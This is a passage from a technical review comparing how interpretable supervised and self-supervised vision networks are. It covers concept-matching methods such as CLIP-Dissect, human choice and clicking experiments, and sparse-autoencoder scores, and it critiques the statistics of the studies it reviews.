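Self-supervised DINO on the transformer came within two points of the supervised ResNet-50. The choice of self-supervised method also mattered. On the ResNet-50, the first version of MoCo scored 55.9, more than 15 points below the third version. The gap between an early contrastive network and a recent one was larger than the gap between the recent one and a supervised network.

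The supervised network's lead is also hard to interpret because the test resembles supervised training. The concept list includes the ImageNet labels that the network learned to predict. The clusters come from ImageNet's training photos, and there are exactly as many clusters as ImageNet classes. With neural collapse, the clustering will recover the classes, so a single concept will predict each cluster. Ben-Shaul and colleagues found that much of this clustering by class is specific to the training photos. Part of the 12-point gap could therefore come from the choice of photos and labels.

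Laina and colleagues measured how much each group of concepts adds to the ImageNet labels, though only for self-supervised networks. For the first MoCo, the ImageNet labels alone gave a score of 47.7, and adding objects, scenes or materials raised it by nearly 3 points each. For MoCo-v3, the labels alone gave 67.7. Adding objects raised this by 1.5 points, and adding scenes or materials by 0.3 or less. So MoCo-v3, which was trained without labels, groups photos largely by ImageNet class. This may be partly because people selected ImageNet's photos.

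Some groups in self-supervised networks make sense to people but have no ImageNet label of their own. MoCo-v2, an earlier contrastive network, had two clusters that both matched the label "French horn", which ImageNet uses whether or not someone is playing the horn. With ImageNet labels alone, the difference between the clusters would have looked like noise, and the linear model could tell them apart only after Laina and colleagues added concepts such as "person" and "human hand".

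Laina and colleagues repeated the test on Places-365, a collection of scene photos, and removed the ImageNet labels from the concept list. Four self-supervised ResNet-50s scored between 54.8 and 58.3, in roughly the same order as before. The test did not include the supervised network, so it can't show how much of that network's lead depends on ImageNet.

*The Signs Were Always There* has the same weakness, since it relies on groups of ImageNet classes. At least one unit passed the detection threshold for 11 of the 12 groups in the supervised network and for 9 in DINOv2. A combined vote of several units ranked an image from the group above an outside image 97.7% of the time in the supervised network and 83.1% in DINOv2. The supervised network's units therefore reflect these 12 categories more clearly, but this does not show whether DINOv2's remaining units respond to things that people would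 find harder to name.

### From 1,197 concepts to 20,000 words

A longer vocabulary should reduce this bias, but making pixel labels for thousands of new concepts would take a great deal of human work. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, let CLIP do the matching instead. Their method takes any set of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP turns each image and each word into a vector, and the dot product of the two indicates how well the word fits the image. The method also records the average activation of a unit on each image. It then gives the unit the word with the highest value of

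score = log E[p(word | B)] − λ log p(word)

where B stands for the images that activate the unit most and λ is a constant. The first term rewards words that fit those images, and the second penalizes words that fit almost any image.

The output units of a classifier offer a good test, because the correct name of each unit is its class. Oikarinen and Weng labeled the output units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and used a language model to compare each label with the true name, with 1 meaning the same:

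| Concept list | Images | Similarity to true name |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| 20,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.53 |
| ImageNet class names | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| 20,000 common words | Broden | 0.39 |
| 20,000 common words | CIFAR-100 | 0.37 |

The units were the same in every row, but how clear they appeared depended on how closely the words and images resembled the network's training data. Network Dissection, with Broden's images and concepts, reached 0.30 on these units. In a scene classifier, 267 of the 365 output units had a class name that also appears in Broden, so the right name was on Network Dissection's list. It found that name for 44% of them, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect.

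Output units are an easy case because people chose what each one represents. For 500 randomly chosen units, CLIP-Dissect's description was a good match for about 65.5% on average. A longer list of concepts does not fully remove the dependence on concepts people have named, because a unit still needs a single English word that CLIP connects with the right images. A unit for "the left edge of something furry" would therefore score badly in any network.

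*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to compare four vision transformers of the same size: a supervised model, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. Each model has 12 blocks, and the study labeled the 768 output units of every block using the 20,000-word list. It used about 113,000 images from Broden and ImageNet's validation set.

The concepts matched to units changed in much the same way from block to block in all four networks. Early blocks had fewer than 100 distinct concepts, mostly colours, and many units shared a label. In the first block of the supervised network, 19 units had the label "green". Textures and materials became more common in the middle blocks, and objects, animals and plants became more common towards the end. The late blocks had about twice as many distinct concepts as the early ones. The supervised network tended to have the most distinct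 concepts and MAE the fewest. In DINOv2, the number fell slightly over the early blocks and jumped in the last block.

The supervised network's lead depends on how Dorszewski and colleagues decided which labels to trust. They kept a unit's label only if its score was above the average for that block, which left an average of 309 to 331 labeled units per block in all four networks, whatever the quality of the labels. The procedure therefore cannot show which network has the larger share of readable units. DINOv2, which is self-supervised, had the strongest labels, with an average cutoff of 0.21 compared with 0.17 for the others. Dorszewski and colleagues say that a single fixed cutoff would make DINOv2 stand out with more concepts, and they suggest that its units may be more specialized.

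The networks also differed in the kinds of concepts they represented. In MAE's middle blocks, almost half of the labeled units represented textures or materials, more than in the other networks. This resembles the older finding about colouring and tracking, and representing texture should help a network predict missing pixels. DINOv2 was closer to the supervised network, with a very high share of units for animals, plants and other natural things in its late blocks. In CLIP's late blocks, about a quarter of the labeled units represented activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

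Dorszewski and colleagues then continued training DINOv2, CLIP and the supervised network on labelled images of 200 bird species or 8 types of blood cell. The number of distinct concepts in the late blocks generally fell, and the remaining concepts shifted towards ones relevant to the task, such as colours and textures for the blood cells. Training on a narrow set of labels can therefore remove nameable units that the network had before.

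The four networks had different training data, which limits what one can conclude about the effects of their training objectives. The supervised network was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, while DINOv2 and CLIP each had their own datasets.

A single word is also a crude description of a unit that responds to several things. *Compositional explanations* search for the logical combination of concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", that best overlaps with the unit's activations. Earlier versions relied on human pixel labels, so they had the same limits as collections like Broden. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced these labels with the output of a segmentation model that can outline whatever a user names. Users can look at the first results, add missing concepts and run the search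 again.

La Rosa and Gilpin tested this on 512 units of a scene classifier. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges, while Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5%. The IoU was about the same with machine-made masks as with human ones. It was 0.079 with machine-made masks and 0.070 with human ones for the highest activations, and 0.212 and 0.219 for the lowest. People no longer have to outline each concept by hand, so a comparison of training objectives could use concepts that suit the self-supervised network as well as the supervised one. Researchers have also scored SAE features, which are directions that need not match a unit, against annotated concepts.

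### Which patches belong to the same object

Some properties that people find meaningful don't depend on the name of any concept. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether a network represents that two patches of an image belong to the same object. They trained a probe on pairs of patches from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. If x and y are the network's vectors for the two patches, the probe computes

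p = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ project the vectors into a much smaller space, where their dot product should be high when both patches come from the same object. A linear probe, which adds the two vectors' contributions without multiplying them, did clearly worse. An analysis that used only linear probes would therefore have missed much of the information about whether two patches come from the same object.

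Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Li and colleagues resized the images so that every network divided them into the same patches, and took the best layer of each. The results for the large version of each network were:

| Network | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain over 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 64% |
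| Supervised | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% |

The strongest and weakest networks are both self-supervised, and the supervised one lies between them. On this property, the pretext task matters more than whether the training used labels. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns about objects because it has to give matching outputs for different views of a scene, which often contain the same objects. ImageNet labels provide a weaker signal because they name only the main object. MAE can perhaps fill in many patches from nearby colours and textures without learning where one object ends. Li and colleagues caution that researchers still need to work out how each objective produces its effect.

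The probe found more than object categories in DINOv2. Comparing patches directly was more accurate than first classifying each patch and then comparing the classes. Li and colleagues also made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's middle layers, the probe increasingly picked out the individual car to which a patch belonged, but in later layers it treated all the red cars as one group. The probe worked best 78% of the way through the large DINOv2, 39% through the supervised network and 13% through MAE, so comparing only their last layers could have given a different result.

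DINOv2 appears to use this information. When Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of an image, a standard score for outlining objects from the network's features fell from 44.1% to 39.2%, and the network's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

Network size does not explain DINOv2's lead over the supervised network, since even the small DINOv2 reached 86.7%. The lead might come from DINOv2's much larger training set, if that set contains more crowded scenes than ImageNet.

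## Tests of how well people understand the features

Researchers can also show people some of the images that activate a unit or belong to a cluster, then test what they learned. Such tests don't need a concept vocabulary, but the choice of task can change which network appears more interpretable.

### Learning a network's own categories

In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested whether people can learn the groups into which self-supervised networks sort images. They took 3,000 clusters of ImageNet photos from each of two networks. One, SeLa, assigns photos to clusters during training. The other was the first version of MoCo, whose vectors they clustered after training. In each trial, a participant saw ten photos from one cluster and chose which of two new photos belonged with them, so guessing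 would be right half the time.

The clusters differed in purity, a measure of how closely a cluster matches a single ImageNet class:

purity = 1 − H(label) / log 1000

H(label) is the uncertainty about the ImageNet label of a random photo from the cluster. Purity is 1 if all the photos share a label, 0.67 if they are spread evenly over 10 labels and 0.33 if over 100. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some purity ranges. The wrong photo was either a random one from outside the cluster or one from the most similar other cluster.

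| Purity | SeLa, random | MoCo, random | SeLa, similar | MoCo, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 89.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 |

When the wrong photos were chosen at random, people were right 99.0% of the time for ImageNet's own classes and almost as often for most of the self-supervised clusters. A cluster with a purity of 0.45 is as mixed as one spread evenly over about 45 labels, yet people were right about 94% of the time for clusters in that range. A group of photos can therefore be easy to recognize even if it spans dozens of ImageNet classes. Other clusters were narrower than a class. For example, SeLa separated indoor volleyball from beach volleyball, which share one ImageNet label.

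Accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% when the wrong photo came from the most similar cluster. Laina and colleagues attribute this to the number of clusters. There were three times as many clusters as ImageNet classes, which probably split some natural groups. They did not run this harder test on ImageNet classes, so it is unclear how well people would separate two similar breeds of dog after seeing ten photos of one.

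In a second experiment, people saw a short written description instead of the ten photos. They were right 84.2% of the time for SeLa's least pure clusters, 78.3% for MoCo's, and at least 94% in every other purity range. With ImageNet's class names as descriptions, they were right 95.6% of the time. Descriptions sometimes worked better than photos, since people may not see what ten blurry pictures of different things have in common until they read "low quality photo".

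These results are evidence that people can understand categories learned by networks trained without labels. They do not show whether supervised training produces categories that are easier to understand, because the experiment compared the clusters with classes that people had defined, not with clusters from a supervised network. Laina and colleagues tested ten clusters from each purity range, regardless of how many clusters fell in that range, so the averages do not describe a typical cluster.

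### Choosing between two images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a similar choice task to compare single units in nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then had to pick which of two new images activates it strongly. The experiment covered 767 units and had more than 1,900 participants. Of 133,310 trials, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

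The experiment tested whether larger networks and larger datasets make units easier to understand. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photos and others on 400 million captioned images. People were right about 80% of the time for all of them, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and the recent ConvNeXt and vision transformer did worse.

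Seven of the nine networks learned from class labels and two were versions of CLIP, so the experiment included no purely self-supervised network. The closest comparison of objectives is between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet labels and one on captions. Their average scores were similar, even though both the objective and the training data differed. In both CLIP networks, units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than units in early layers, while this trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained only on ImageNet. Testing only the last layer could therefore make CLIP seem easier to understand than it is as a whole.

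A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. Accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the two ResNet-50s with images that activate a unit less extremely, such as images from the 99th percentile of its activations. People had learned to recognize what drives a unit to its maximum, which is only a small part of what the unit does.

Colin and colleagues found that people can also answer this task by elimination. If all the weakly activating images show corn and so does one of the two new images, a participant can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure the effect, they replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32,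 compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Elimination helped people more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32, which can change the networks' order. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline, and ViT-B/32 is more than 26 points above its own. Subtracting a baseline is a rough correction, since people may rely less on elimination when the other images are informative. Colin and colleagues also ran the control on only two of the nine networks. Still, small differences on this task are hard to trust if this correction can reverse a three-point difference.

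### The same test without people

Human trials are expensive, which is why the 2023 experiment covered only a small sample of each network's units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to human judgments. For each new image q, their method computes

Δ(q) = (average similarity to the strongly activating images) − (average similarity to the weakly activating images)

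If q⁺ is the correct choice and q⁻ the wrong one, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. The average of p over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. Suppose the correct image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the wrong image has 0.35 and 0.4. Then Δ is 0.3 for the correct image and −0.05 for the wrong one, so p is above one half.

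The score correlated with the human results at 0.80 across units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human answers allows. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick units that nobody had tested, and people did much better on those with the highest scores than on those with the lowest.

The formula has the same weakness that Colin and colleagues found in the human task. Suppose the strongly activating images have nothing in common, so both new images resemble them equally. If the wrong image resembles the weakly activating images more than the correct one does, Δ(q⁻) is lower than Δ(q⁺), and p is above one half even though nobody could describe the unit.

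Because they did not have to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and they differed mostly in their lowest-scoring units. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Similarly, when they trained a single ResNet-50, its average score peaked after the first pass through the data and then fell as accuracy rose, perhaps because more complex detectors replaced simple ones for colours and shapes.

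Zimmermann and colleagues do not report results by training objective, although this collection could in principle be used to compare objectives. It includes networks that began with self-supervised pretraining, such as SEER and a version of ConvNeXt pretrained by masked reconstruction. It also includes close pairs, such as SEER's RegNetY-320 and the same architecture trained with labels from the start. However, all the self-supervised networks were trained further on ImageNet labels before the test, which may have changed the units that self-supervised pretraining produced.

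In published results, EVA-02 small, which was first trained with masked prediction, scored 0.890 at an ImageNet accuracy of 85.7%, while a vision transformer pretrained with labels scored 0.871 at 85.8%. The two networks also differ in size and in how finely they divide an image, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the pretraining objective. But it shows that a network can start without labels, learn from them later and still score relatively well.

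### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks in which there is no wrong image to eliminate. They also replaced single units with features from sparse autoencoders. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) had compared single units with these features in tests on people. It showed that single units can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

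Colin and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each of six vision transformers, using the last layer's activations for every patch of about 1.28 million ImageNet photos. This produced 7,680 features per network, or 3,840 for the smaller ViT-S. To choose which features to test, they trained a linear probe to predict ImageNet classes from each network's activations. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a prediction by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the class score was to small changes in that activation. By this measure, a feature that is very active in a photo of a mud turtle contributes nothing to the prediction "mud turtle" if changing its activation slightly would not affect that score.

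All six networks processed the same 559 photos, one from each of 559 broad groups of ImageNet classes. For every photo, Colin and colleagues selected the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction, which made 1,677 trials per network. They left out features active on more than 10% of patches. Some features were selected for several photos, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for the supervised ViT-B. The researchers preferred to test many features a few times each, because a pilot had shown that this makes a network's average more reliable than testing the same features repeatedly.

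Participants learned about a feature from an image generated to activate it, nine photos that activate it strongly, and a heatmap of where it fires in each photo. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes.

In the clicking task, participants saw a new photo and clicked where they expected the feature to fire. The score compares the clicked pixel with the rest of that photo's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share of pixels with a value below the heatmap's average. Then

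s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is less than m  
s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click scores 0.5 if it lands on a pixel of average value and 1 if it lands on the hottest pixel. Suppose a feature fires on a turtle's eyes, and 80% of the pixels in its heatmap are below average. A click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20, or 0.875. A click on a pixel hotter than 40% of them scores 0.25.

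Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance level for every feature, but by the formula, random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the share of pixels below the average. This is 0.5 when half the pixels are below the average and 0.35 in the turtle example. The scale therefore puts features that fire in one small spot at a disadvantage. The networks with the highest scores had more of these features, so the flaw would tend to understate their lead.

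In the other task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to measure how plausible each description was, by comparing the text with small crops around the hottest point of each of the nine photos. They also used a language model to measure agreement, or how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were. If descriptions differ and confidence is low, the feature is probably ambiguous. Confident descriptions that don't fit the images suggest that the feature is misleading.

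### The scores of the six networks

About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the checks on attention and on understanding of the task. They provided about 13,400 of the more than 15,000 responses. The click scores below are on a scale up to 100, and the click, plausibility and agreement scores are medians:

| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
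| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B did better than the four networks of the same size trained without class labels, on both clicks and descriptions, and the differences were statistically significant. The plausibility scores look close together because they fall within a small part of the possible range. A description paired with images of a different feature scores 0.19 on average. ViT-B's descriptions score 0.083 above this baseline and DINOv2's score 0.069 above it, which is more than four fifths of ViT-B's margin.

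DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement and the second lowest for plausibility, yet people were most confident about its features. Researchers who find DINOv2's features easy to name may therefore be wrong about many of them. For the other networks too, confidence was only weakly related to how well the descriptions fit.

The click scores also vary a lot within each kind of training. The two supervised networks are 5.7 points apart, almost as far as ViT-B is from DINOv3. DINOv3 and DINOv2, which both use self-distillation, are 8.6 points apart. The smaller supervised network leads CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point. The test includes only one supervised network of ViT-B's size, so it is hard to say how much of ViT-B's lead comes from supervised training rather than from that particular network.

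### How well the gap holds up

The click score assumes that the RISE heatmap correctly shows where a feature fires. Colin and colleagues tested this by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, which also works by altering parts of the image. In a separate check, they trained a second autoencoder from a different random starting point and kept only the features that had a close match in both:

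| Network | Original score | HSIC heatmaps | Matched features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 |

The choice of heatmap makes a large difference. With HSIC, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Colin and colleagues conclude that the broad order of the networks holds, and ViT-B stays first while DINOv2 and SigLIP stay last. But the correlation between the two rankings is 0.71, which is not statistically significant for six networks. Lower scores are expected with HSIC because the participants had learned about each feature from RISE heatmaps, but this does not explain why the supervised networks lost 11 to 12 points and the two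 DINO networks only 6 to 7.

The clicks therefore indicate a clear gap between ViT-B and DINOv2, which is still 8.9 points with HSIC. They are much weaker evidence of a general gap between supervised and self-supervised networks, because DINOv3, which is also self-supervised, nearly matches ViT-B.

The autoencoders seem to affect the results less. Restricting the test to matched features changed no network's score by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead. The autoencoders captured about 72% of the variation in the supervised networks' activations, 80% in DINOv2's and 90% in SigLIP's. Colin and colleagues argue that these differences cannot explain the results, because ViT-S and ViT-B are almost equal on this measure but not in their click scores. The comparison still covers more of what DINOv2 and SigLIP encode than of what the supervised networks encode. Automatic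 scores for autoencoder features are another way to check such comparisons.

The gap in the description scores is more robust. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models that compare text and images, and both supervised networks scored higher than the other four every time. SigLIP's features had the lowest plausibility even when SigLIP was used for the scoring, so the result does not come from a model giving its own features higher scores. Both supervised networks also stayed ahead when the scoring used whole photos without the heatmaps, although participants had still seen the heatmaps.

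Even a reliable gap would not show that the missing labels caused it, because the networks also learned from different images, a factor that Colin and colleagues did not examine. They attribute the gap to large-scale pretraining because the self-supervised networks and those trained on captions all scored below ViT-B, but none of these four networks learned to predict class labels either. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it includes no self-supervised network trained on the same images as the supervised ones. Other experiments have matched the training data.

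The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised networks. This is an inference, since Colin and colleagues did not test other ways of choosing them. They selected the features that contribute most to predicting ImageNet classes, which is the task that supervised networks learn directly. A supervised network may well have a feature for turtle shells that contributes strongly to "mud turtle". DINOv2 was trained without class labels, so the probe has to predict the class from features that developed for another purpose.

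*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke down DINOv2's activations into 32,000 features and measured how much each one contributes to different tasks. Classifying ImageNet photos relied on what the paper calls "Elsewhere" features, which fire across the image except on the object itself. Finding the outlines of objects and estimating depth often relied on different features, with little overlap.

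An Elsewhere feature would mislead people in the clicking task. Someone who sees nine photos of rabbits may well click on the rabbit in the tenth and score low, because the feature fires everywhere except on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues did not test people, however, and they used a different autoencoder. Colin and colleagues also excluded features that are active on more than 10% of patches, which may have removed some Elsewhere features from their experiment. If enough of them remained, DINOv2's low score would be a fair measure of how hard its ImageNet predictions are to follow, but a poor measure of its features as a whole, since those that matter for outlines or depth might be easier to understand.

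Colin and colleagues add that nearly all their networks are the size of ViT-B, so the gap could shrink or reverse in larger ones. The models that score the descriptions also have biases. Using the same scorer for every network keeps these biases constant but does not remove them.

### What goes with readable features

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the networks that could explain the differences. One was locality, or how tightly a feature's activation is concentrated in an image. They measured it on the heatmaps with

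H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, H is 1 if all the activation is in one pixel, 0.59 if two pixels share it equally and 0 if all four share it equally. Networks with more local features had higher click scores (correlation 0.91), more plausible descriptions (0.99) and more agreement between people (0.82).

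A plausible reason for this is that a feature that fires on a turtle's eye gives people something specific to name, while one that fires across half the photo leaves them guessing what the active parts share. But locality and the click scores both depend on the same heatmaps, so errors in the heatmaps could affect both numbers. This is less of a problem for the link between locality and descriptions. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a link between locality and understanding among single units in their 2023 experiment, but neither a clear peak in a unit's activation map nor rare activation reliably predicted how well people did. Locality may therefore help distinguish these six networks without predicting well how understandable an individual unit is.

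DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which could explain its lead over DINOv2. If so, a change within self-supervised training closed more than half of the gap between DINOv2 and the supervised ViT-B. The two DINO networks differ in other ways, such as patch size, so this explanation is untested.

The other property was agreement with people about similarity. To test this, researchers ask people to pick the odd one out of three images and check whether a network's vectors lead to the same choice. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) lists the scores for each network. On broad differences between kinds of things, the supervised ViT-B agreed with people 50.6% of the time, CLIP 50.7%, DINOv3 43.3%, DINOv2 41.9% and SigLIP 40.8%, compared with 33% for guessing. On fine visual differences,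 all six networks scored between 83% and 88%. Only agreement on broad differences correlated with higher click scores (0.84).

This fits the idea that class labels teach a network to categorize things as people do. Captions can apparently teach this too, as with CLIP, but SigLIP also learned from captions and scored lowest. On a second dataset of broad similarity judgments, the correlation with click scores was 0.71 but not statistically significant.

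All these correlations are calculated from only six networks, so one unusual network can change them considerably. With six points, an ordinary correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds about 0.81. Colin and colleagues describe theirs as rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the networks. But the published scores for clicks and broad similarity give an ordinary correlation of about 0.83 and a rank correlation of only 0.77. A rank correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in ten.

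The small number of networks also weakens the claim in the title *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy, but the correlation was −0.48, and six networks are too few to tell a moderate relation from none. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found about the same correlation across 835 networks using their automatic score.

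An experiment that changes one network is more informative than a correlation across several. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compares DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match human similarity judgments. People understood the adjusted version's features significantly better than those of the other two, and its features were more local but less visually rich. Human guidance after pretraining can therefore make a self-supervised network easier to understand, though part of the gain may come from losing detail that people would otherwise have to explain.

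## Sparse autoencoders and automatic interpretability scores

Automatic scores for SAE features need no human participants, so researchers can apply them to many dictionaries and datasets. But for the same self-supervised and supervised networks, two such scores lead to opposite conclusions about which type is harder to interpret.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let e be a network's activations for one image patch. An SAE turns e into a much longer vector z, with one number per dictionary entry, and then rebuilds e from z:

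z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)  
ê = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and the b terms are offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary entry, so ê is a sum of these directions, weighted by z. The function σ sets many of the numbers in z to zero. In the basic version, training minimizes

loss = ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of z, so it is lower when few entries are active.

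The earlier toy layer had the directions (1, 1) for a dog, (1, −1) for a wheel and (0, 1) for grass. A dog on a lawn produces (1, 2). An SAE with these three entries can rebuild this exactly as one dog plus one grass, or as one wheel plus three grass. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the correct reading. But if dogs nearly always stood on grass, a single entry for "dog on grass" would lower the penalty further. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that an accurate and sparse reconstruction does not guarantee that the entries mean anything to people.

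Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE, each with 12,288 entries. The vanilla SAE uses the loss above. The TopK SAE keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The matching-pursuit SAE picks the entry that best fits the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this 100 times on what remains. On average, about 50% of the entries were active in the vanilla SAE, 20% in the TopK SAE and 0.8% in the matching-pursuit SAE. Only the matching-pursuit SAE is about as sparse as the SAEs of Colin and colleagues.

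### Two automatic scores

The Monosemanticity Score measures how alike the images are that activate a feature. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A second network, the reference encoder, turns N images into vectors, and the cosine similarity sₙₘ measures how alike images n and m are. The method also rescales the feature's activations so that aₙ, its activation on image n, lies between 0 and 1. The published formula is

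MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / N(N − 1)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images. A pair has a large influence only if both images activate the feature strongly.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment with 1,000 questions. Each question showed the top 16 images for each of two features or units and asked which set focused more on the same thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 56% of the time when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and more than 90% of the time when they differed by more than 0.5. All the features came from CLIP and SigLIP, so the study did not test the score on a supervised classifier or a self-supervised network.

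The Autointerpretability Score (AIS) measures how well a written description predicts where a feature fires. Researchers first used it on language models, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images:

1. Train an SAE on the network's activations for image patches.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Find the ten images that activate the feature most. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask for one sentence on what the feature responds to.
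4. Give the language model that sentence along with the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the feature's activation in each square, from 0 to 10.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A language model described one DINOv2 feature as responding mainly to green vegetation. Predictions based on this description had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations, even though several were 9 where the real value was 5. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so overestimating all the high values barely lowers it.

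An SAE's AIS is the average score of its 200 features with the highest average activation, which make up less than 2% of the dictionary.

### Opposite answers from the same networks

Chiaburu and colleagues applied both scores to DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer (ViT). They used three image collections: CUB, which contains only birds, 100 classes from ImageNet, and Caltech 101, which shows single objects. The results for DINOv2 and the supervised ViT were:

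| SAE | Images | MS, DINOv2 | MS, supervised | AIS, DINOv2 | AIS, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | CUB | 0.050 | 0.106 | 0.349 | 0.162 |
| Vanilla | ImageNet | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.280 | 0.211 |
| Vanilla | Caltech | 0.012 | 0.083 | 0.205 | 0.151 |
| TopK | CUB | 0.022 | 0.058 | 0.162 | 0.023 |
| TopK | ImageNet | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| TopK | Caltech | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.048 |
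| Matching pursuit | CUB | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.348 | 0.282 |
| Matching pursuit | ImageNet | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.433 | 0.422 |
| Matching pursuit | Caltech | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.376 | 0.383 |

The supervised ViT has the higher Monosemanticity Score in all nine rows, and DINOv2 has the higher AIS in eight. These counts come from reading the published table row by row. Chiaburu and colleagues instead studied whether interpretability scores agree with one another. Across all 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset, they found no strong correlation between the two scores.

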